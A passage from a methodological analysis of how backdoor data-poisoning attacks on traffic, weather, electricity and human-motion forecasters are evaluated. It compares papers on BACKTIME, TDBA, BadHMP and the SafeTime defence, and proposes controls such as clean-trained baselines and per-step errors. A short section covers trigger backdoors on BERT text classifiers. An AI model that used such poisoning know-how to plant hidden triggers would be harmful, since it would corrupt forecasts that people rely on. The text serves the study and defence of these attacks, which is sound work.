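On PEMS04, all four poisoned FEDformers have much lower errors than the benign one. An unusually bad benign result is a more likely explanation than a benefit from poisoning. The benign FEDformer has the lowest error of the three architectures on the other two traffic datasets but the highest on PEMS04, where all eight poisoned versions of the other two architectures do worse than their benign versions. One failed run could explain the benign FEDformer's average error of 28.83. For example, if two of the three seeds had errors of 21, an error of 44.5 on the third would produce that average. A misprint is unlikely because the printed average over architectures agrees with 28.83.

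Obioma and colleagues later trained FEDformers on three poisoned versions of PEMS04 and got errors of 21.1 or 21.2. Replacing the suspicious targets before training made almost no difference. Their training settings differ from Lin and colleagues', so this is not an exact replication, but it also suggests that a normal error for this network is about 21. The 17.95 for random triggers looks odd too, so the errors in this row may vary a lot between runs.

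The bad FEDformer reference reverses the conclusion for PEMS04. Averaged over three architectures, the benign error is 24.34 and the BACKTIME error is 22.60, so the attack appears to reduce clean-input error by 7%. Without FEDformer, the attack increases it by 4.8%.

On Weather, BACKTIME lowers the average error from 12.75 to 8.43. TimesNet accounts for three quarters of the fall, but the other two architectures also improve. This pattern is the reverse of the one on PEMS04, since only BACKTIME improves on the benign model and the three other kinds of poison leave every architecture at least slightly worse. The effect is similar but smaller on ETTm1, a dataset of transformer temperature and load, where BACKTIME lowers the error of all three architectures, from 1.25 to 1.14 on average, and the other poisons raise it. Because every architecture improves on both datasets, a single failed benign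 run cannot explain the lower errors.

One possible cause is that BACKTIME, unlike the random version, poisons the moments that a clean-trained model forecasts worst. Obioma and colleagues found that Weather contains special codes in place of missing readings. A model would forecast these codes very badly, so BACKTIME would tend to select them and overwrite some with plausible values. The poisoned training data could then contain fewer of these codes than the original.

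The tests by Liu and colleagues allow a partial check of this explanation, because all the attacks they reran used BACKTIME's choice of moments. Their Autoformers have errors of 8.86 with random triggers, 8.31 with Manhattan and 8.39 with BACKTIME, all well below Lin and colleagues' benign 10.47, as the explanation predicts. The TimesNet errors do not fit. They are 20.60, 23.56 and 14.28 in the same order, so the low value of 8.38 did not recur even with BACKTIME's own triggers. TimesNet's error probably just varies a great deal on this dataset. The comparison is loose, since the benign and poisoned models come from different papers.

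Anyone repeating the experiment should also check that they are using the same dataset. Lin and colleagues describe Weather as four years of hourly readings of 12 variables from US locations, which would be about 35,000 time steps. Elsewhere they list 21 variables and 52,696 time steps. The web address they cite belongs to a German weather station, which Obioma and colleagues also give as the source of their 21-variable Weather data.

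Several causes could produce results like these, and each has a check that would confirm or exclude it.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| One or more benign runs failed | Publish the error and training curve for every seed, and train more benign models |
| The two kinds of model had different training settings | Train both from one script, with the same learning rate, number of epochs and rule for picking the final version |
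| The evaluator scored them differently | Run all saved models on one clean test file with one scoring program |
| The poison overwrote missing or corrupt readings | Train a benign model that ignores those same readings |
| Any small disturbance of the data helps training | Change the same readings by random amounts, without planting a trigger or target |

The check for corrupt readings is the most informative one for Weather. If the benign error falls to about 8.4 once training ignores the readings that BACKTIME overwrites, the backdoor is not the cause of the improvement. The published benign model would also be a poor reference, because careful data preparation would have removed the missing-value codes before training.

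### A dataset on which the attack does clear harm

Obioma and colleagues report the opposite result for Electricity, a collection of 321 load series. Averaged over six architectures and three seeds, the clean-input error is 611 for models poisoned with BACKTIME and 369 for models trained on the clean series, an increase of 66%. This far exceeds any tolerance mentioned so far and is much too large to be chance, because the error on this dataset varies between seeds by a few per cent at most.

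Lin and colleagues' claim that the attack preserves forecasting ability does not hold in general. They did not test Electricity, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Across five datasets, Obioma and colleagues' clean-trained models have 10.7% less clean-input error than the BACKTIME models. Most of that difference comes from Electricity. On the other four datasets, the difference averages roughly 3% to 4%, which might pass a 5% tolerance.

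They don't explain why clean-input forecasts get so much worse on Electricity, but timing may contribute. In the version of the attack aimed at one of the six architectures, 85% of the poisoned events on Electricity fall within the same four hours of the day. A model could learn to predict disturbed values at those hours even without a trigger. Measuring clean-input error by hour of day would show whether this happens. Any such effect usually stops short of the full target, since without a trigger the poisoned models' forecasts are closer to the target than to the truth in only 2.8% of cases.

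### Separate errors for attacked and unattacked variables

An average over all variables can hide damage to the few that the attacker altered. Suppose a traffic attack alters 30% of the sensors and damages forecasts only for those, and all sensors have similar benign errors. A 5% tolerance on the overall average would then allow the error on the altered sensors to rise by 17%. If the attacker altered only one sensor out of 358, its error could grow to almost 19 times the benign value before the average rose by 5%. Nguyen and colleagues give this dilution as a reason why defences that evaluate whole training examples miss the poison, since the unaltered variables dominate any measure taken over all variables.

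Some evidence suggests that the damage does concentrate there. On Weather, Obioma and colleagues found that nearly every attack altered four variables that are hard to predict from the others. Their defence can only replace the targets of such variables with poor estimates, which should make forecasts worse, but clean-input error still fell. They attribute this to the harm the attack had already done to those four variables.

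The units also distort clean-input error. Obioma and colleagues measure it in each dataset's original units, so series with larger values count for more. In two of their tests on a FEDformer, the attacker altered just one of the 321 Electricity series. The average error over all the series was 290 when the altered series was an ordinary one and about 400 when it had far larger values. This comparison is rough because the two attacks also differed in timing and target. If the whole gap of 110 arose on the one altered series, that series' own error rose by about 35,000, and an evaluator who saw only the average might conclude that the model had become worse at forecasting electricity in general.

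Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting clean-input error separately for altered and unaltered variables, relative to the benign model's error on the same variables. Each group needs this comparison because attackers may choose variables that were already hard to forecast. The equivalence test then applies to each group, and the attack preserves normal forecasts only if both groups pass. Liu and colleagues' error for positions outside the target can't replace this measurement because it comes from triggered inputs.

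Some attacks alter different variables in each poisoned event. Liu and colleagues choose a new random 30% each time, so nearly every variable is altered at some point in the training set. The evaluator can list the error for each variable next to the number of times the attack altered it. In *BadHMP*, ordinary movements of the left arm are most likely to resemble the trigger, so the left arm's joints need their own clean-input error. The published errors are averages over 22 joints.

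## Measuring whether the trigger produces the attacker's forecast

A low target error is evidence of a backdoor only if the target is far from what would have happened anyway. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract a clean-trained model's target error from the poisoned model's when they look for the time steps in the PEMS03 traffic series that are easiest to poison. They sort the time steps into ten groups by how badly a clean-trained model forecasts them, poison one group at a time and train a new model on each result. Judged by this difference in target error, the attack works best at the time steps that are hardest to forecast.

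A plain difference can be larger because the benign model's forecast was further from the target. If the benign model misses the target by 40 vehicles at one moment and by 10 at another, a perfect attack lowers the error by 40 and 10 respectively. Dividing the reduction by the benign error gives 100% in both cases, but this ratio becomes unstable when the benign error is close to zero. Publishing both errors is safer, since readers can then calculate the difference or the ratio.

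### Targets close to the natural future

Xu and colleagues call the frozen-skeleton target "jammed" in the first version of their motion attack. The benign model's error against this target is the distance the model predicts the joints will move.

Suppose a person's joints move at a steady 100 mm per second and the benign model predicts this correctly. The jammed target keeps the joints where they started, so after 80 milliseconds the benign model's target error is 8 mm. A victim model with a target error of 3 mm is only 5 mm closer to the target. After one second the benign model's target error is 100 mm, and a victim target error of 3 mm would be strong evidence of a backdoor. If the person stands still, the jammed target is the true future, so the test can't detect the attack.

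The moving targets in a later version don't have this weakness. On Human3.6M, the benign model's target error 80 milliseconds ahead is between 34.6 and 39.5 mm for each of the 15 actions, while the victim model's average is 3.1 mm. The benign error depends on where the target lies, so each target needs its own benign result, and these errors can't be used as the reference for a jammed target.

The average target error also depends on the mix of test sequences. A model that has learned no backdoor might have a jammed-target error of 5 mm when people are nearly still and 100 mm when they move. Its average target error would be 62 mm if 400 of 1,000 test sequences showed people who are nearly still, and 14.5 mm if 900 did.

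*BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, calculates the success rate only from test items whose true label is not already the target label, so a correct prediction cannot count as a successful attack. An evaluator of forecasts can similarly leave out sequences whose true future lies within a set distance of the target. The benign model's typical error is a reasonable choice for that distance, and the evaluator should fix it before looking at the victim model's results. For a jammed target, where the forecast shows a worker standing still, this also keeps the test focused on dangerous cases, because a robot relying on that forecast causes harm only when the worker moves.

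### A success rate for continuous forecasts

Obioma and colleagues turn each triggered forecast into a hit or a miss by comparing two distances. Write $\hat y$ for the forecast, $\tilde y$ for the target and $y$ for the true continuation, each over the steps $t$ that the target covers. For a set $\mathcal P$ of pairs, each made up of one test window $w$ and one attacked series $c$, the attack success rate is

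$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(w,c)\in\mathcal P}\mathbb 1\left[\sum_t\left|\hat y_t-\tilde y_t\right|<\sum_t\left|\hat y_t-y_t\right|\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, so a tie counts as a miss.

For a single value, the midpoint between the truth and the target separates failure from success. If the truth is 100 vehicles and the target is 140, the midpoint is 120. A forecast of 115 fails because it is 15 from the truth and 25 from the target. A forecast of 125 succeeds, although it misses the target by 15. Any forecast above 120 succeeds, however high it is. Even 300 counts, because it is 160 from the target and 200 from the truth.

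When errors are summed over several steps, a large deviation at one step can decide whether the attack counts as a success. Suppose the true values at three consecutive steps are 100, 100 and 100, and the attacker's targets are 105, 110 and 160. A forecast of 100, 100 and 140 has a total absolute error of 40 against the truth and 35 against the target, so the attack counts as a success even though the forecast matches the truth exactly at two of the three steps.

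The success rate does not measure how far a forecast misses the target. On the Electricity dataset, Obioma and colleagues tested DEBA-MTS, an attack that uses reconstruction error to choose which data to poison, and IFBA, which adapts its triggers to the input. DEBA-MTS had a success rate of 0.999 and a target error of 168, while IFBA had a success rate of 0.925 and a target error of 1,847. The two attacks altered different series, so differences in the size of the readings may explain some of the gap in target error. Even so, the success rates are little help in judging whether the attacker can dictate a particular value.

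Target error doesn't measure how close the forecast is to the true future. In the same tests, BACKTIME had a target error of 21.6 vehicles on PEMS08 and a success rate of 0.746. TDBA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, had almost the same target error on PEMS03, 21.4 vehicles, but a success rate of 0.614. A forecast that misses the target by 21 vehicles can fall on either side of the midpoint between the target and the truth, depending on how far apart they are.

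The rate has no units, so an evaluator can meaningfully average it across traffic and electricity data, which isn't possible with vehicle counts and electrical loads. A few very large errors also can't dominate it. An evaluator who needs precision can add a second, stricter rate that counts only forecasts within a stated distance of the target. With a limit of 10 vehicles, the forecast of 125 in the example above would fail.

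### Hits without a trigger

Ordinary error can put a forecast closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. Suppose the true value is 100 and a benign model's forecasts are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 20. If the target is 140, a forecast is closer to the target when it exceeds 120, which happens 16% of the time. If the target is 110, the forecast only has to exceed 105, which happens 40% of the time. This percentage approaches 50% as the target approaches the truth.

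The implanted effect corrects for this by subtracting the no-trigger rate, which Obioma and colleagues measure on the same victim model and targets with the trigger removed.

If the implanted effect is zero or negative, the trigger does not increase the share of forecasts that are nearer to the target. A model that always predicts the target has a success rate of 1 and a no-trigger rate of 1, so its implanted effect is zero. This score is right because the model ignores the trigger, and it would also fail any test of fidelity.

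Subtracting the no-trigger rate from the success rate can reveal a difference between attacks that look equally strong. On PEMS03, DEBA-MTS and IFBA had success rates of 0.925 and 0.915, but their no-trigger rates were 0.130 and 0.276. Their implanted effects were therefore 0.795 and 0.639.

Obioma and colleagues average their results for BACKTIME and TDBA over five datasets and six architectures, with three training runs for each combination. The implanted effect is 0.795 − 0.151 = 0.644 for BACKTIME and 0.540 − 0.355 = 0.185 for TDBA, which is less than a third as large. Comparing only the success rates would understate this difference, because TDBA's success rate is about two thirds of BACKTIME's.

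A high no-trigger rate also limits how large the implanted effect can be, since only forecasts that would otherwise miss can become hits. The largest possible effect is 0.645 for TDBA and 0.849 for BACKTIME. The measured effects are 29% and 76% of those maximums, so the limit explains little of the difference between them.

The implanted effect is a net figure. If the trigger turns 30 of 100 forecasts from misses into hits and 10 from hits into misses, the effect is 0.20, the same as if it had only turned 20 misses into hits. An evaluator who saves the runs with and without the trigger can count the two kinds of change separately. Many changes from hit to miss would suggest that the trigger disturbs the forecast without reliably moving it toward the attacker's target.

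### The response of models that nobody poisoned

The no-trigger rate is measured on the victim model itself, so the implanted effect still includes any response to the trigger that the model would have had if trained on clean data. Obioma and colleagues found that BACKTIME's triggers raise the share of hits by 0.115 in clean-trained models, and TDBA's raise it by 0.207.

They report these figures next to the implanted effects but do not subtract one from the other. The table below includes the differences. The no-trigger rates of the clean-trained models are also calculated by subtracting the response to the trigger from the success rate.

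| Attack and model | With trigger | Without trigger | Response to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACKTIME, victim | 0.795 | 0.151 | 0.644 |
| BACKTIME, clean-trained | 0.230 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| BACKTIME, difference | 0.565 | 0.036 | 0.529 |
| TDBA, victim | 0.540 | 0.355 | 0.185 |
| TDBA, clean-trained | 0.489 | 0.282 | 0.207 |
| TDBA, difference | 0.051 | 0.073 | −0.022 |

BACKTIME has a remaining effect of about 0.53, while TDBA has essentially none on average (−0.022). The negative value is too small to show that poisoning weakened the response to the trigger, particularly because the clean-trained results are reported without the spread across training runs. TDBA may still have worked on some datasets or architectures, since the average could hide differences between them.

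Ordinary forecasting error helps to explain TDBA's high success rate. When models were trained on clean data and given inputs without a trigger, 28% of their forecasts were still nearer to TDBA's targets than to the truth, compared with 11.5% for BACKTIME's targets. TDBA's targets can start later in the forecast, where errors tend to be larger and more often leave a forecast nearer to the target than to the truth.

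The difference columns also show that poisoning raised the no-trigger rate by 0.036 for BACKTIME and 0.073 for TDBA, so the victim models drifted towards the target even on clean inputs. If the evaluator subtracts only the clean-trained models' triggered rate, this drift counts in the attack's favour and TDBA scores 0.051. Subtracting the full response removes the drift, which doesn't depend on the trigger. The second calculation is better for a backdoor, because a backdoor is supposed to stay inactive until the trigger appears.

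### The same control in tests of classifiers

The single subtraction has a precedent in work on text. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier on clean data and another on poisoned data, then tested both on the same triggered test set. They call the difference between the two success rates the attack success rate difference. Some of the attacks they examined use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, and an older one inserts fixed words.

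These are some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model. SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative.

| Trigger | Dataset | Clean-trained | Poisoned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points |
| Poetic style | SST-2 | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points |
| Sentence structure | SST-2 | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
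| Inserted words | SST-2 | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |

All four attacks have success rates of at least 90%, but poisoning accounts for almost none of the first attack's success. Shen and colleagues consider an attack's strength significantly overestimated if its success rate on a clean-trained model is more than a quarter of its rate on a poisoned model. Both forecasting attacks meet this criterion, with ratios of 0.29 for BACKTIME, just above the threshold, and 0.91 for TDBA.

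Their formula takes the absolute value of the difference, but an evaluator of forecasts should keep the sign. If poisoning made a model less responsive to the trigger, the absolute value would turn that failure into a positive score, which matters for results as close to zero as TDBA's.

Shen and colleagues identify two reasons why clean-trained classifiers respond to the trigger. First, rewriting a sentence can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier then makes ordinary mistakes. They put 21.1% of the poetic SST-2 test sentences in this group. Second, the rewriting sometimes changes what a sentence means, so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one.

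Both reasons also apply to forecasts. A trigger may be so unusual that the model makes a large error, sometimes in the attacker's direction, or it may change how the series would naturally continue. Obioma and colleagues tried eight variants of their BACKTIME-based attack on PEMS03. The success rate on clean-trained models was 0.177 to 0.196 for seven variants and 0.321 for the one with a smooth trigger. A smooth rise or fall probably resembles an ordinary trend more closely than a jagged one does. On Electricity, however, the success rate with the smooth trigger was only 0.024, so smoothness alone doesn't determine how a clean-trained model responds.

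The evaluator inserts the trigger into a traffic recording and uses the recorded future as the reference. This is correct if the attacker falsifies the data feed, because false data doesn't affect the real traffic. But Liu and colleagues also consider an attacker who creates the trigger by controlling real traffic at an intersection. This changes the future traffic too, so a forecast that differs from the recording may be accurate, and a test based on old recordings can't measure whether the attack succeeds.

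An optimised trigger can also change a model's output without any poisoning. In tests on image classifiers, *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports a success rate of up to 0.4565 on a clean model and up to 0.9898 after implanting the backdoor. An attacker who designs a trigger using a stand-in model may find a pattern that misleads many models of the same kind. BACKTIME and TDBA both use stand-in models, so their evaluation needs a control model trained on clean data, even when the trigger doesn't look like a natural trend.

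### What the clean-trained response does not settle

Subtracting the clean-trained model's response assumes that the victim model would have kept that response. Another control by Obioma and colleagues casts doubt on this. They trained models on histories that still contained the triggers, but replaced all the futures of the attacked series with estimates of ordinary values. The response to the trigger fell to 0.011 for BACKTIME and 0.022 for TDBA, far below that of models trained on clean data.

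Models trained on triggers followed by ordinary futures apparently learn to ignore the triggers. TDBA's false futures add 0.163 relative to these models, so the victim models did learn something from the poisoned data. This control is also imperfect, because the estimated futures may make a model less sensitive to recent movements in general.

Comparing the backdoored model with models trained on harmless triggers isolates the effect of the false futures. For judging the threat, a comparison with clean-trained models is more useful because it measures what the attacker gained by poisoning the data. An attacker who gets the same response from a clean-trained model has no reason to risk tampering with its training data.

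### Why TDBA looks strong in one paper and weak in another

Liu and colleagues cite target error as evidence that TDBA is stronger than BACKTIME. They tested two versions of TDBA, which generate the trigger differently. The table compares their averages with those of Obioma and colleagues for the four datasets that both groups used.

| Dataset | Liu and colleagues, BACKTIME | Liu and colleagues, TDBA | Obioma and colleagues, BACKTIME | Obioma and colleagues, TDBA |
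|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 22.04 | 19.72 and 17.21 | 17.5 | 21.4 |
| PEMS04 | 30.75 | 27.40 and 27.85 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| PEMS08 | 25.10 | 17.79 and 17.52 | 21.6 | 26.2 |
| Weather | 23.22 | 3.48 and 3.68 | 31.0 | 51.0 |

The two papers rank the attacks in opposite order even when both use target error, so the difference between a distance and a rate does not fully explain their disagreement. TDBA has the lower target error on all four datasets in the first paper but the higher error on all four in the second.

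The position of the target probably explains much of the reversal. A seven-step target can start at six different places in a 12-step forecast. Liu and colleagues train each BACKTIME model with the target in one fixed place but vary the place in their test, so the trained position is right for only about one series in six. This is a fair test of whether an attack can handle varying delays, which TDBA was built to do, but it is a poor measure of how strongly BACKTIME can produce its own target. The other paper tests BACKTIME on its own kind of target, which is probably easier.

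TDBA's staggered targets may also weaken the effect that the model learns. BACKTIME's implanted effect on PEMS03 nearly disappears when the poison reaches different sensors at different times. The same cause could be at work in TDBA, though its effect may weaken less because its targets are spread over only a few steps.

The success rate may hide a partial effect. Suppose the truth is 100, the target is 140, and a trigger moves a clean-trained model's forecast to 105 and a victim model's to 118. Poisoning has lowered the target error by 37%, from 35 to 22, but the success rate is zero for both models because neither forecast passes the midpoint of 120. TDBA could be moving many forecasts toward the target without carrying them past the midpoint. Checking this would require the clean-trained models' target error on TDBA's triggered inputs, but Obioma and colleagues give only success rates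 for those models.

Differences in the data and models explain less of the weak result. The fifth dataset is electrical transformer readings in one paper and Electricity in the other. TDBA's implanted effect on Electricity is only 0.052, but leaving that dataset out raises the average only from 0.185 to 0.218. Obioma and colleagues also test three architectures that Liu and colleagues did not. One of them, Informer, barely responds to either attack. However, the average effect on TimesNet, one of the original three, is only 0.084, so the new architectures don't fully explain the weak result.

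Training settings could also matter. Obioma and colleagues train every model for 100 epochs at one learning rate. They use the loss function from the attacks' released code, so the loss is an unlikely cause. They also attack the same 30% of series throughout, whereas Liu and colleagues draw a new 30% for each poisoned event. Attacking the same series gives the model more poisoned examples of each one, which should, if anything, make the attack easier to learn.

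That choice may contribute to the gap on Weather, where TDBA's target error is about 14 times higher in the second paper. Nearly every Weather attack in that paper includes the four hard-to-predict variables, and the error is averaged over only the six or seven attacked variables. With a fresh draw each time, the average covers all 21 variables. The choice can't fully explain the gap, because BACKTIME's error differs far less between the papers. The target sizes or versions of the data may also have differed.

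Both groups have an interest in the result. Liu and colleagues propose the attack, and Obioma and colleagues propose SafeTime, a defence against it. Defenders gain little by making an attack look weak, because removing a strong one is more impressive, but they may put less effort into making someone else's attack work well. The clean-trained control only partly addresses this concern. It shows that poisoning added nothing on average in Obioma and colleagues' version of TDBA, but a better version may be possible.

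Without the same control, the low errors that Liu and colleagues report are not enough to show a strong backdoor. In their tests on Weather, random triggers reach a target error of 13.42, and the Manhattan method, which copies natural readings, reaches 7.39. Both are lower than BACKTIME's 23.22, so TDBA's error of 3.48 may be partly due to targets that are easy to approach. Running clean-trained versions of their three architectures on their existing triggered test set would show whether it is. TDBA implants a strong backdoor on Weather if those models miss the targets by 30 or more, but almost none if they miss by 4.

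## Reporting both errors step by step over the prediction horizon

Xu and colleagues test motion forecasts that cover 25 frames, and Liu and colleagues test traffic forecasts that cover 12 steps. The first step is usually much easier to predict than the last, so a reported error means little unless the reader knows which steps it covers.

### The error at one step and the average up to that step

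Suppose a model misplaces a hand by 10, 20, 30 and 40 mm in four successive frames. The pointwise error at the fourth frame is 40 mm. The cumulative error, which averages all frames up to the fourth, is 25 mm. Papers have printed both kinds of number under the same heading. With $e_h$ for the pointwise error at step $h$ and $A_h$ for the cumulative error,

$$A_h=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}e_k,\qquad e_h=hA_h-(h-1)A_{h-1}.$$

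The second equation recovers the pointwise error when a paper gives the cumulative error at every step. In the example, the pointwise error at step 4 is 4 × 25 − 3 × 20 = 40. If the paper gives cumulative errors only at frames 14 and 25, a reader can recover the average error over the eleven frames after frame 14, but not the error at any one of them.

The formulas for CDE and BDE in *BadHMP* average over all 25 future frames, which would give one number per model for each metric, but the tables list separate values at 80, 400, 560 and 1000 milliseconds (frames 2, 10, 14 and 25). These are almost certainly pointwise errors. The benign LTD network has clean-input errors of 12.4, 62.4, 81.9 and 118.3 mm at the four times, close to the pointwise errors of 12.7, 63.5, 81.1 and 113.0 mm that Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured for the same network in *Skeleton-Parted Graph Scattering Networks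 for 3D Human Motion Prediction*. Joining the four *BadHMP* values with straight lines gives an average of about 70 mm over the whole second, well below the 118.3 mm listed at 1000 milliseconds.

Other motion papers have the same mismatch between formula and tables. Dang, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *MSR-GCN*, print almost the same formula as Xu and colleagues, including the squared distance that gives the wrong unit, so the mistake may have been copied from one paper to the next. The formula in *Forecasting Distillation* averages over the observed frames as well as the predicted ones, although its tables also list single times. If a model reproduces 50 observed frames exactly and then predicts 25, that formula, taken literally, would divide its error by three.

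### A documented mix-up in motion prediction

Li and colleagues read the test code of STS-GCN, a motion predictor published in 2021, and found that the error listed at 1000 milliseconds was the average over all frames up to that time. Most earlier papers had reported the error at that frame alone, so STS-GCN looked better than it was. After changing the code to match the earlier papers, Li and colleagues measured an error of 113.3 mm at 1000 milliseconds, practically the same as the 113.0 mm of the older LTD network.

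Sun, Cui and colleagues noticed the same difference and restated the STS-GCN errors frame by frame in *Overlooked Poses Actually Make Sense* (2022). Guo, Du and colleagues kept the two conventions separate by putting averages over time periods in their own table in *Back to MLP* (2022). The review *Recent Advances in Deterministic Human Motion Prediction* (2023) still found no unified evaluation standard in the field.

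Li and colleagues also found that STS-GCN used a separately trained model for each prediction time. In a backdoor evaluation, a results table made this way could combine one model's strong response to the trigger at 80 milliseconds with another model's good clean forecast at 1000 milliseconds, even if no single model had both. The errors at all horizons in a results table should come from the same trained model.

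Cumulative averages can also hide an attack's failure at particular steps. If a triggered forecast misses the attacker's target by 30 vehicles at the first of 12 steps and by 3 at each of the others, the average error over all 12 is 5.25 vehicles. This average does not show that the attack failed at the first step, which may matter most to a controller that acts immediately.

### The two errors in *BadHMP* at four times

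The table gives pointwise errors in millimetres for two of the four combinations that Xu and colleagues tested. HRI is the network from *History Repeats Itself*, and CMU-Mocap is a second motion-capture dataset with eight kinds of action and 25 joints.

| Dataset and network | Measurement | 80 ms | 400 ms | 560 ms | 1000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human3.6M, LTD | Victim, clean-input error | 12.1 | 62.2 | 83.0 | 121.1 |
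| | Victim, target error | 3.1 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| | Benign, target error | 37.1 | 121.1 | 166.7 | 168.5 |
| | Victim's target error as a share of the benign model's | 8% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| CMU-Mocap, HRI | Victim, clean-input error | 10.7 | 43.4 | 57.6 | 87.3 |
| | Victim, target error | 5.4 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| | Benign, target error | 25.6 | 122.3 | 170.3 | 239.5 |
| | Victim's target error as a share of the benign model's | 21% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

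On Human3.6M, the victim's clean-input error grows tenfold between 80 and 1000 milliseconds, while its target error stays below 10 mm. Xu and colleagues count the fact that the target error "accumulates much more slowly" as evidence that the attack succeeds, even for long-term predictions. But the two errors grow at different rates mainly because the attacker's target motion is easier to predict than the real future motion.

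The further ahead a model forecasts, the more the possible outcomes differ. A person who has just lifted a foot will almost certainly still be stepping 80 milliseconds later, but after a second they may have turned, stopped or sat down. If a series has stable statistical behaviour, an optimal forecaster's expected error can't fall as the horizon lengthens, because someone forecasting Monday's traffic on Sunday could ignore Sunday's data and do as well as someone who made the forecast on Saturday. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) turns this principle, which Patton and Timmermann established for squared error, into a statistical test. Forecasts are not optimal if their expected error is lower at a longer horizon. Evaluators can apply the same check to clean-input errors, where a clear fall at a later step may mean the model is badly trained or the scoring program has a mistake.

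The attacker's target has no such uncertainty, because the last input frame determines it exactly. The victim model's remaining error of a few millimetres comes from imperfect learning, and there is no reason to expect it to grow over the horizon as clean-input error does. Any well-learned fixed target would produce a similarly flat target error.

Dividing the victim's target error by the benign model's shows how the response to the trigger changes over the forecast. In both combinations, the response is weakest at 80 milliseconds. On Human3.6M, the 3.1 mm error at that step is the smallest of the four target errors, and the response is weaker only in relative terms because the target has not yet moved far from the natural future. On CMU-Mocap, the victim's error is also larger in millimetres at 80 than at 400 milliseconds, so the victim seems to follow the target less precisely in the first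 frames. Its target error at 80 milliseconds is still 79% lower than the benign model's. Each number comes from one training run, and repeated runs would show whether the response is consistently weaker early in the forecast.

The peak at 560 milliseconds on Human3.6M is less likely to be a property of the attack, because the HRI victim doesn't show it on the same dataset. Its target error rises from 5.3 mm at 400 milliseconds to 6.7 mm at 560 and 7.4 mm at 1000. The benign versions of the two networks have very similar target errors, so the targets were probably the same.

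Reporting errors at only four of 25 frames leaves large gaps, including ten consecutive frames between 560 and 1000 milliseconds. The evaluator has already computed the errors at the other 21 frames, and a plot of both models' errors at every frame takes little space.

### Forecasting one step at a time or all at once

Xu and colleagues attribute the growth of clean-input error to errors that accumulate over time. This can happen when a model predicts one frame, adds it to the input and predicts the next. If such a model overestimates each reading by 2% of the previous one, its forecast is 2% too high after one step and 27% after twelve. *Forecasting Distillation* describes this accumulation as a main difficulty in motion prediction. The LTD network predicts the whole sequence in one pass, but its error still grows with the horizon because the future becomes less certain.

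Neither approach is always more accurate. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann find in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems* that step-by-step forecasts tend to do better with small samples and long horizons, where errors in the estimated parameters matter most. Direct forecasts may do better when the model has the wrong form.

The choice also affects what a backdoor test measures. Suppose a traffic model sees 12 readings, the last four of which are the trigger, and predicts one step at a time. The trigger readings start to drop out of its input at the tenth prediction. Hitting a target late in the forecast then depends partly on the model's own earlier output, and a small early miss can make the later predictions miss too. The evaluator must let the model run on its own predictions, because inserting the correct target value after each step would stop early misses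 from affecting later predictions and make the attack look stronger than it would be in use.

### Simple baselines at each step

The last-value baseline repeats the final observation for the whole forecast. In motion prediction, the predicted person stays frozen, and researchers call this the zero-velocity or no-motion baseline. A constant-velocity baseline assumes that each joint keeps moving at its average speed. If a hand moves 98 mm over 50 input frames (49 steps), it averages 2 mm per frame, so the baseline moves it another 50 mm over the next 25 frames. *Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026), which predicts how animals move, still uses both baselines.

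These baselines can be hard to beat. Martinez, Black and Romero (2017), in *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks*, found that repeating the last pose clearly outperformed the best published networks of the time. Those networks produced a visible jump between the last observed frame and the first predicted one, which repeating the last pose avoids. *Comparison of Spatio-Temporal Models for Human Motion and Pose Forecasting* (2022) still described the baseline as very strong and difficult to improve on.

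In a backdoor evaluation, the baseline shows whether the model had any forecasting skill for the attack to preserve. Suppose the benign and victim models both have a clean-input error of 120 mm at one second. They satisfy the fidelity condition, but if the baseline of repeating the last pose has an error of 115 mm, neither model's forecast is useful at that horizon. The same two models might be far better than the baseline at 80 milliseconds, so the evaluation has to compare them with it at each step.

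The last-value baseline is also useful for interpreting attacker-target error. Its error at each frame is the distance between the attacker's target and the person's present position, which is zero if the target is frozen. The baseline needs no training and has no random variation, but a benign model is still needed to show how an ordinary network responds to triggered inputs. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues report this baseline. For traffic or electricity, the reading from the same hour a day or a week earlier is often a better simple reference than the last value.

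### Targets that fill only part of the forecast

Suppose a 12-step forecast misses the attacker's target by 3 vehicles at each of the seven attacked steps, and misses the true values by 20 at each of the other five. The average error is (7 × 3 + 5 × 20) / 12 = 10.1 vehicles, which describes neither the precise attack on the seven steps nor the poor forecast on the other five.

Liu and colleagues separate the two parts. Write $\mathcal A$ for the set of positions that carry the target, each position being one step $t$ of one variable $c$, and $\mathcal C$ for all other positions in the forecast. With $\hat y$ for the forecast on a triggered input, $\tilde y$ for the target and $y$ for the recorded future,

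$$M_p^a=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{(t,c)\in\mathcal A}\left|\hat y_{t,c}-\tilde y_{t,c}\right|,\qquad M_p^c=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{(t,c)\in\mathcal C}\left|\hat y_{t,c}-y_{t,c}\right|.$$

A third error, M_c, covers the whole forecast on clean inputs. The table gives each error's average over three architectures. TDBA-Inv generates its trigger with a model that forecasts backwards in time, and TDBA-GCN uses a network that represents the relations between variables.

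| Attack | Weather: clean input | Weather: outside target | Weather: inside target | PEMS03: clean input | PEMS03: outside target | PEMS03: inside target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.05 | 13.35 | 13.42 | 18.10 | 15.69 | 23.26 |
| Manhattan | 13.71 | 12.58 | 7.39 | 17.82 | 14.73 | 18.61 |
| BACKTIME | 10.69 | 11.39 | 23.22 | 17.53 | 18.49 | 22.04 |
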